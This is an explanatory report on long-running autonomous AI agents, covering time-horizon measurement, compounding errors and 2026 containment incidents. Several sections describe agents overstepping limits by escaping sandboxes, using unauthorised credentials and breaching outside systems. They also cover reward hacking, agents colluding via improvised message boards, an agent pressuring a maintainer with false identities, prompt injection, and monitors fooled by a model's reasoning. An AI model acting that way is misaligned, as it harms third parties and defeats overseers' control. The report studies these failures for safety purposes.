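# Risks of long-running autonomous AI agents beyond cybersecurity: causes, design and governance

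## What long-running agents are and how long they run

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool to carry it out and observing the result. A long-running agent does this for hours or longer, or across many sessions, with little human input between start and finish. Companies now use such agents for software engineering and research, including research on AI itself. These agents can cause harm even without an attacker. An early mistake can spoil later work that depends on it, the agent's goal can shift during the task, and the people who should check the work may have no practical way to do so. The severity of these risks depends on how the agents work and how much they can do alone.

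### The agent loop

A research team might want to know which of four recipes for training a small language model gives the lowest error on a fixed budget. It gives the question to an agent and asks for a written report in a week. This request is the agent's goal. The agent first writes a plan to try every recipe at a small scale, drop the two worst, repeat the others at full size and write up the results. Its first action is a command that starts a training run. The result comes back as text, such as a table of errors or a crash report, and the agent revises the plan in response. If recipe B runs out of memory, the agent may halve the number of examples that B processes at each step and start it again. The agent repeats this loop of acting, reading the result and revising the plan hundreds or thousands of times. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and results in one run of the agent is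 called its trajectory.

The model at the centre of the loop only turns text into more text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the rest. When the model writes a command, the harness executes it and adds the output to what the model reads next. According to *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), harnesses commonly supply the objective, the tools, the checks on a result and the rules for retrying and stopping. Some start work on a timer, with nobody present. Others require the agent's work to pass an outside test, so that the agent does not decide for itself when it has finished. In the team's case, the harness might wake the agent when a training run ends, repeat a command after a network failure and halt the job when the money runs out. People still write most of this logic, but Shkolnikov notes that some newer systems rewrite parts of their own machinery to raise a score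 that someone else has set.

A week of such work produces more text than fits in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Training logs, error messages and the agent's own reasoning soon fill the window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary, often written by the model itself. The summary leaves out some details. If it gives the error for recipe B but omits the change the agent made after the crash, the agent will go on to compare B with the other recipes as though all four had run under the same conditions.

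Persistent state is anything that outlasts one session and shapes the next, such as notes, memory files, code and data. The agent in the example might keep a log of its decisions, a table of results and the scripts that produced them. If its session ends on Wednesday night, Thursday's session starts with an empty context window and reads those files, which are its only record of the first half of the week. Persistent state can also link agents that never exchange a message. Shkolnikov points out that one agent can change a shared file or database and another can respond to the change.

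A long-running agent differs from a chatbot that answers and stops in three ways. It persists, so a mistake made on Monday can still affect the work on Friday, whereas a chatbot's mistake appears in an answer that a person is about to read. It plans, and most of the steps don't exist when the work begins, so a person who approves the goal has not approved the steps. It also adapts, so by the end of the week it may be following a different procedure from the one anyone reviewed at the start.

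### What the time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how much agents can do alone is the 50% time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues introduced in March 2025 at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and on 66 shorter new ones, mostly in software and machine learning, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks the results, the last step is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time and find where it crosses 50%.

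In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The older tasks were no longer hard enough, and METR had warned on its page since May 2026 that it could not use them to reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

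A horizon of 27 hours measures a task's difficulty in hours of human work, not how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error. An agent can also run for longer than the hours of human work a task requires. The agent in the week-long example may spend most of its week waiting for training runs to end, while a person might need only two days of actual work to do the same job.

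METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. The week of experiments includes both kinds of work, since the four small training runs are independent of one another, but the choice of what to run at full size depends on all of them.

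The human in the comparison is a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new hire, and somebody who already knew the project would usually be quicker. "Half the time" is an average across tasks. When METR gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, but it has none for 99%, which is probably the figure that anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended would most like to have. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

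Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as people ordinarily differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour horizon could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger human testers took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

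The scale is also uneven near the bottom. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily more difficult after that. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so this unevenness cannot explain it.

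### What changed during 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent official assessment at the start of 2026, concluded that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for sustained periods. It was published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts and from nominees of over 30 countries. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but they had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. The assessment was soon outdated, although its half-hour figure is not directly comparable with METR's 27 hours, which requires success only half the time.

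In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discussed agents that work for hours, days or even weeks, including an internal model that had disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The February judgement is therefore out of date about what agents can take on. The more recent evidence on how dependably they do this work is mixed, and much of it comes from the companies that build the models.

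### Agents at work

OpenAI's September figures cover its own research organisation, which includes engineers and managers. Before June 2026, the total running time of its coding agents was below the total working time of its people. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Many agents run at the same time, so the ratio shows how much work people delegate but does not measure how long any single agent runs. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

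The kind of work agents do has also changed. In January they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of that, along with more technical help and monitoring of training runs. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. High-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' output. OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

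They also still step in during the work. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This share is approximate, because an AI classifier sorted the tasks and the company left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Still, it qualifies the word "autonomous", since a good part of the success on longer tasks comes from an agent and a person working together.

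OpenAI published a second set of figures in November, in its follow-up to *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents were now completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model for its users. The top researchers' agents were using up to $23,000 of computing a day.

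If agents complete a little under half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's real research work is probably near that length. This is roughly a tenth of the 27 hours that METR measured on tasks with checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found an even wider gap at 80% success, with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios should be treated with caution because Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of model capability, without METR measurements of the same models. A company's real requests may also include some that nobody could fulfil, an objection that Naam discusses. The direction of the gap is more convincing than its size, because other tests outside the AI companies also found a gap in that direction.

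METR's own November tests are among them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tasks in those tests that called for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

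Training is part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. A single assignment can contain both kinds of work. In the week of experiments, a program can confirm that a training run finished and that the table of errors matches the logs. Someone who understands the question has to judge whether the agent dropped the right two recipes on Tuesday and whether its report draws a fair conclusion.

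## How these risks differ from security threats

Computer security has the most established methods for limiting the harm that software can do, but those methods assume an opponent. No opponent is involved when a long-running agent drops the wrong training recipe, and most of the usual protections will not stop it.

### How security practice reasons

Security analysts start with an asset, anything worth protecting, such as a database of experimental results. They ask who might attack it and which weakness that attacker could exploit, then choose a control that removes the weakness or limits the damage. If a rival could get in with a password that ten people share, the analyst gives each person a separate login and adds a second login step. In this sense, a security threat is a possible harm in which a person or program exploits a weakness to act against the owner.

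Much of agent security relies on five kinds of control. Access rights determine which files, tools and commands an agent can use, and good practice is to grant only those its task requires. Isolation keeps the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment from which it should not be able to reach other systems. Input filters check the web pages, emails and files an agent reads for hostile instructions. Identity checks establish which person or agent made a request, and logs record what each of them did.

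Input filters matter more for agents than for ordinary software because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. An attacker can hide commands in material the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let specially written emails extract private data without any action by the user. It also cites tests in which attackers manipulated outside content to get past eight defences and succeeded half the time.

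The survey sorts threats to agents into five groups: prompt injection and related tricks, cyberattacks and misuse of tools, attacks that pass between agents, weaknesses in the surrounding interface, and concerns about governance and autonomy. Nearly all the detail concerns deliberate attacks. The exception is what Chhabra and colleagues call unintentional prompt injection, in which a badly worded request overrides the system's rules or a long conversation gradually changes how the agent behaves. Security researchers therefore recognise that agents can cause harm without an attacker, but they treat that harm as a problem with the input text. Their remedies are better input checks, better context management and closer adherence to instructions. Even with these remedies, an agent can draw a wrong conclusion from clean data and clear instructions.

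Official guidance had a similar gap when the survey appeared. Chhabra and colleagues describe the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk-management profile for generative AI as a baseline that still needed adapting to autonomous agents.

### How safety engineering reasons

Safety engineers study accidents, which can happen without an attacker. In one influential approach, the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents often arise from how people, software and procedures interact, even when each part works as designed. On this view, safety depends on keeping the whole system within certain limits. For example, a research team might require a second person to confirm that an original result is redundant before anyone deletes it.

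The analysis runs in the opposite direction from a security analysis, starting with the loss the team wants to avoid and working back to the actions that could cause it. The team then identifies the conditions that make an ordinary action dangerous. Harm can come from the action itself, from taking it too early or too late, from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long, or from not taking it. Deleting a database row is harmless if the row is a duplicate but a serious loss if it is the only copy. The command and the permission are the same in both cases, so inspecting them will not show which case applies.

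Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses Leveson's accident model (STAMP) and the hazard analysis built on it (STPA) to study how people could lose control of AI systems. An online essay named after Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* describes loss of control more as an unfolding process, or even a vicious cycle, than as a single decisive moment. It recommends looking "up the chain" from a deployment to the systems around it, such as monitoring.

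### One ruined database, four causes

Suppose the team with the four training recipes also keeps a database of results from several years of experiments. The team asks an agent to spend a few days removing duplicates and standardising the entries, and by the end of the week the database is ruined. This could have happened in at least four ways.

- **Planted instructions.** An outsider hid a command in a public dataset that the agent consulted, and the agent followed it and overwrote the results.
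- **Stolen credentials.** Someone obtained a researcher's password, logged in and deleted the records.
- **Misjudgement.** The agent found groups of runs with identical settings and kept only the latest of each. The runs were deliberate repeats, which the team needs in order to tell a real improvement from chance. The agent had permission to delete rows, and it reported that it had removed 3,000 duplicates.
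- **Leaving the assigned environment.** The team gave the agent a copy of the database to work on, but the copy lacked a table that the task required. The agent found login details for the live database in a shared folder, finished the job there and overwrote results that colleagues were still adding.

| Control | Planted instructions | Stolen credentials | Misjudgement | Leaving the environment |
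|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Limit the damage | Limit the damage to what that account can do | Allow the deletions, which the task requires | Fail once the agent has a working login |
| Isolation | Helps if it keeps out outside material | Can block logins from elsewhere | No effect, since the database is inside | Stops the agent, unless the sandbox has a gap |
| Input filtering | Catches some hostile text | No effect | No effect, since no text was hostile | No effect |
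| Identity checks | No effect, since the agent uses its own account | A second login step can stop the thief | No effect, since the right agent is at work | Can expose an agent using a person's login |
| Logging | Records actions that nobody on the team requested | Records a login from an unusual place | Records thousands of permitted deletions | Records a connection outside the assignment |

None of the controls catches the misjudgement, because each checks only whether an action follows rules about who may do what, where and on whose instructions. The deletions followed all of those rules. They were wrong because the repeats were deliberate, which the access rules do not specify. The log records the damage in full, but only a reader who knows how the team designs its experiments would recognise it.

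Security practice can still reduce the harm. The team could have let the agent mark rows for deletion without deleting them, and a backup would let the team restore the old database. But both measures help only if somebody notices the problem, and a backup is of little use to a colleague who has already published a conclusion based on the tidied data. Tighter access rights can also get in the way, since an agent that cannot remove anything cannot do the job. Checking the outcome would probably work better here. If the team had recalculated the spread of its published results before and after the tidying, the missing repeats would have been obvious.

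The agent that left its environment posed both a security threat and the kind of risk this report covers. Nobody attacked the team, and the agent was trying to finish the team's task. But it used a login nobody had given it to enter a system outside its assignment, as an intruder would, and the same controls work against both. Most of the best-known agent incidents of 2026 were similarly mixed.

### What happened in summer 2026

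In July 2026 OpenAI ran several of its models with reduced safeguards to measure how well they could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

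The agents mostly discussed tasks they were stuck on. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated independently. According to METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had joined the exchange of messages and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack.

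Most of the agents already had the answers to their tasks when they attacked Hugging Face. They carried on because they believed the scoring software also checked how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

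The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further case in August. It had deliberately given agents internet access to test the full extent of their abilities. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented false identities and pressed the volunteer maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

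### A failure of containment

Many security practitioners thought the companies had neglected basic precautions. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that commentators had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's had an open connection by mistake, and the UK institute's had one by design. In Martin's view, nobody was monitoring the tests in any of these cases.

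The companies' own evidence supports much of this. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these evaluations. When the company later applied the software to the records, it found that staff would have been alerted more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, models were less likely to compromise infrastructure, by a factor of more than 100, when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

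OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, that responders traced it to the agents' improvised message board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team closed a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

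That response is reasonable if the problem is a weakness in a server. But it didn't change the agents or their tasks, some of which may have had no solution, so the pressure to find another workaround remained. A safety engineer would have asked why the agents sought a message board and who had the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on the second question. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

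### A failure of alignment

An alignment failure occurs when a model's own behaviour departs from what people intend, however secure its environment is. Cotra sees the OpenAI incident as an alignment failure. She told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that concentrating only on securing the test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AI companies have enormous commercial reasons to train this behaviour out of their models but have not managed to.

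Both companies have moved towards this view. OpenAI filed its first announcement (2026) under "Security". It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. On 30 July, Anthropic called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour.

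Anthropic changed its mind partly because of the results when it reran the models from points within the original incidents and altered the evidence they saw. If the models had simply believed that they were in a simulation, clearer signs of reality should have stopped them, but these signs mostly did not stop Claude Mythos 5. It acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped on its own during the original incident but continued in most of the reruns.

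Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. This conclusion is strongly supported for Mythos 5 but less so for Opus 4.7, which misunderstood what the exercise allowed, much like the agent that deleted the repeats. Anthropic also regrets relying so heavily in July on the models' written reasoning, since a model does not always write down what drives its behaviour.

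### An old shortcut with a new name

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because she thinks it draws attention away from the decisions of the people who gave capable agents the tools and access to do damage. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Techdirt also objects to describing software as though it were a person. Machine-learning systems have long found unintended ways to get a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. In an example from OpenAI, a program learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting points and never finished the race.

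There is good evidence that reward hacking contributed. OpenAI found that during a training run for the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that training then rewarded this behavior. In a more direct test, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

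Mitchell is therefore probably right about where much of the behaviour comes from. It is still an alignment problem, because a habit of cheating learned in training is one way a model's behaviour can depart from what people intend. The blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts many of the reasons given for playing down the incident, including that AI systems have cheated on tests for years, but argues that playing it down misses what matters about it.

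"Rogue" is misleading if it implies that the agents had goals of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The OpenAI case is less clear, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group. One noted that it should not harm real systems, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline. Others read the same messages and refused to take part.

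### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they apply this view to the events of the summer and try to reconcile the security and AI safety communities.

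They agree with security practitioners that the incidents were primarily a security problem, that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately, and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They also agree with the safety community that the problem is urgent, and they reject the idea that thirty-year-old methods will be enough. Their main recommendation is to direct additional spending to AI control, meaning security designed for AI agents, because they expect more from it than from further work on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies are run.

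In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. This matters for their proposal because control methods only work if companies use them.

The central objection, that control without alignment is insufficient, predates the essay. It appears in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 article by a group that includes the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Cotra's warning about a losing battle makes the same point in practical terms. The disagreement is about whether controls can improve as fast as the agents do. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that they can, given enough investment. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling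 Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has so far fallen behind.

The evidence from the summer is mixed. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. A human reviewer who relies on an agent's own account of its work could make the same mistake.

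### What carries over to ordinary work

Agents in all of these tests had instructions to break into something, which most research and software projects do not involve. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where its products also have extra safeguards. But it has also happened outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer to try to reverse their rejection of its code.

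Some of the conditions that led to the incidents are common in ordinary projects. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks as they reasoned more about a problem. Many research questions have no good answer, and an agent given a week to find one may also have write access to everything it needs. It can then do damage inside its sandbox, where containment measures would not detect anything unusual.

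Better alignment would not remove the risk either. A well-aligned agent would be more likely to ask before deleting 3,000 rows and less likely to ignore a sign that they mattered. But it could still make a reasonable, good-faith mistake about what counts as a duplicate.

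## How errors accumulate over a long run

A chatbot that makes one mistake in a thousand answers is very reliable, but an agent with the same error rate per step may not be, because a single run can take thousands of steps.

### The arithmetic of many steps

In the simplest model, a run has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. A mistake on one step does not change the odds on any other, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that the whole run succeeds is then p^n. A run of 2,000 steps succeeds about 14% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per step, and about 82% of the time at 99.99%.

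A short test would barely separate an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step from one with 99.99%. Over 100 steps, the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same model to argue that short benchmarks understate progress. An agent with accuracy p per step finishes n steps with probability p^n, so the longest run it can finish with success rate s is n = ln(s)/ln(p). The first agent has an even chance of finishing about 690 steps and the second about 6,900, so a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy makes the run ten times longer.

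To finish 2,000 steps 99% of the time, an agent would need a much lower error rate, at most about one mistake in 200,000 steps.

### The half-life of an agent

Steps are hard to count in practice, since an agent can do the same work with one long script or fifty short commands. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring a task in the minutes a skilled person would need for it. He assumed that the agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

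S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the length of the task and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting S(t) equal to s and taking logarithms gives t = T50 × ln(s)/ln(0.5). The last column below applies this to the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026.

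| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 2.3 minutes |

If the model is right, an agent that completes half of the jobs that take a person more than three working days is 99% reliable only on jobs that take a person less than half an hour.

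Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, which needs an extra parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is reasonably close to the predicted 0.32. The next results fitted less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

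### Whether the failure rate is constant

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. He accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k). This is the half-life model when k is 1. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly close to 0.6.

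This change matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot at high reliability. With k at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and a 99% horizon of less than 90 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord notes that METR's puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The failure rate may also appear to fall only because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of a set of tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Even if the failure rate is constant within each task, success across the whole set falls by a quarter over the first hour of task length and by only a sixth over the second, because the agent has already failed many of the hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves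 in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, for most models, METR's curve could come equally well from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task.

If each task has its own constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to succeed at a task four times in a row as to succeed once at an equally difficult task that is four times as long. The horizon for four straight successes should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary one. According to Zhao, a separate analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In the formula above, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6 for a given task, so the risk of failure grows faster than the length of the task.

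Zhao's own estimates give weak support for the same conclusion. They show a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in METR's first data release, and for three of the five that had enough data in the second. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the second release that people had timed, the effect was no longer clear for any of the ten strongest models.

A constant failure rate therefore describes METR's data poorly, although the direction of the error depends on whether the analysis allows for differences between tasks. All of this work used METR's older task collections, so its findings may not hold for the harder tasks behind the 27-hour figure. The 8.7-hour and 23-minute figures only roughly illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks, and the 23-minute figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

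Measurements are also sparse for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calculates that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten because METR's method ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

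### Why a long task can be harder from the start

A k above 1 could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they go on, or that longer tasks are harder per minute from the beginning. Knowing only whether each run succeeded isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Zhao ran an experiment that checked every step.

Zhao tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, on 100 chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. In the pilot, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long version. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 cut accuracy on the first 48 by more than 31 percentage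 points.

The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect, even though they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) on Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave that model the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate fell back to that of a short task. This supports dividing long work into stages, but someone or something has to check the result that each stage passes to the next.

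The models were small and did arithmetic without tools, and a large agent might handle the longer lists without trouble. Even so, the experiment undermines the half-life model's assumption that an hour of work carries the same risk at any point in a run.

### Consistent success

An agent that tries the same task several times tends either to keep succeeding or to keep failing, as METR's results for GPT-5 suggested. Zhao cites a finding that every run had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

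This helps anyone who assigns the same kind of job many times, because a few trials show which jobs to keep away from the agent. The remaining jobs are harder to judge, because one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. If the ratio from METR's older data also held for the newest models, a 27-hour horizon for one success would fall to between 11 and 12 hours for four successes in a row.

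The gap between accuracy on a single try and consistent accuracy exists even when the first is high. If an agent gets an easy judgement right 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. Consistent accuracy is more relevant to a long run, which can call for the same kind of easy judgement hundreds of times.

### Repairing mistakes

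The p^n model assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Agents do better than the model predicts when they can see that something has gone wrong, such as when a training run crashes.

Even imperfect error correction has a large effect. Over 2,000 steps at 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent makes two mistakes on average. If it finds and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 99.99% and its success rate rises from 14% to 82%.

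Ord's 2025 model assumes a constant failure rate, and he took its good fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to be better. In METR's tests, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, it would fall to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Better recovery from mistakes could explain the difference, but so could the mix of stronger and weaker people in the sample.

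### How earlier mistakes cause new ones

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most plausible way, so if the text contains many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a plausible continuation.

To test this, they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter English words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error when it had to answer without reasoning first.

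The accuracy of individual turns also fell. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so carrying a wrong total forward did not in itself lower this accuracy. The drop could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

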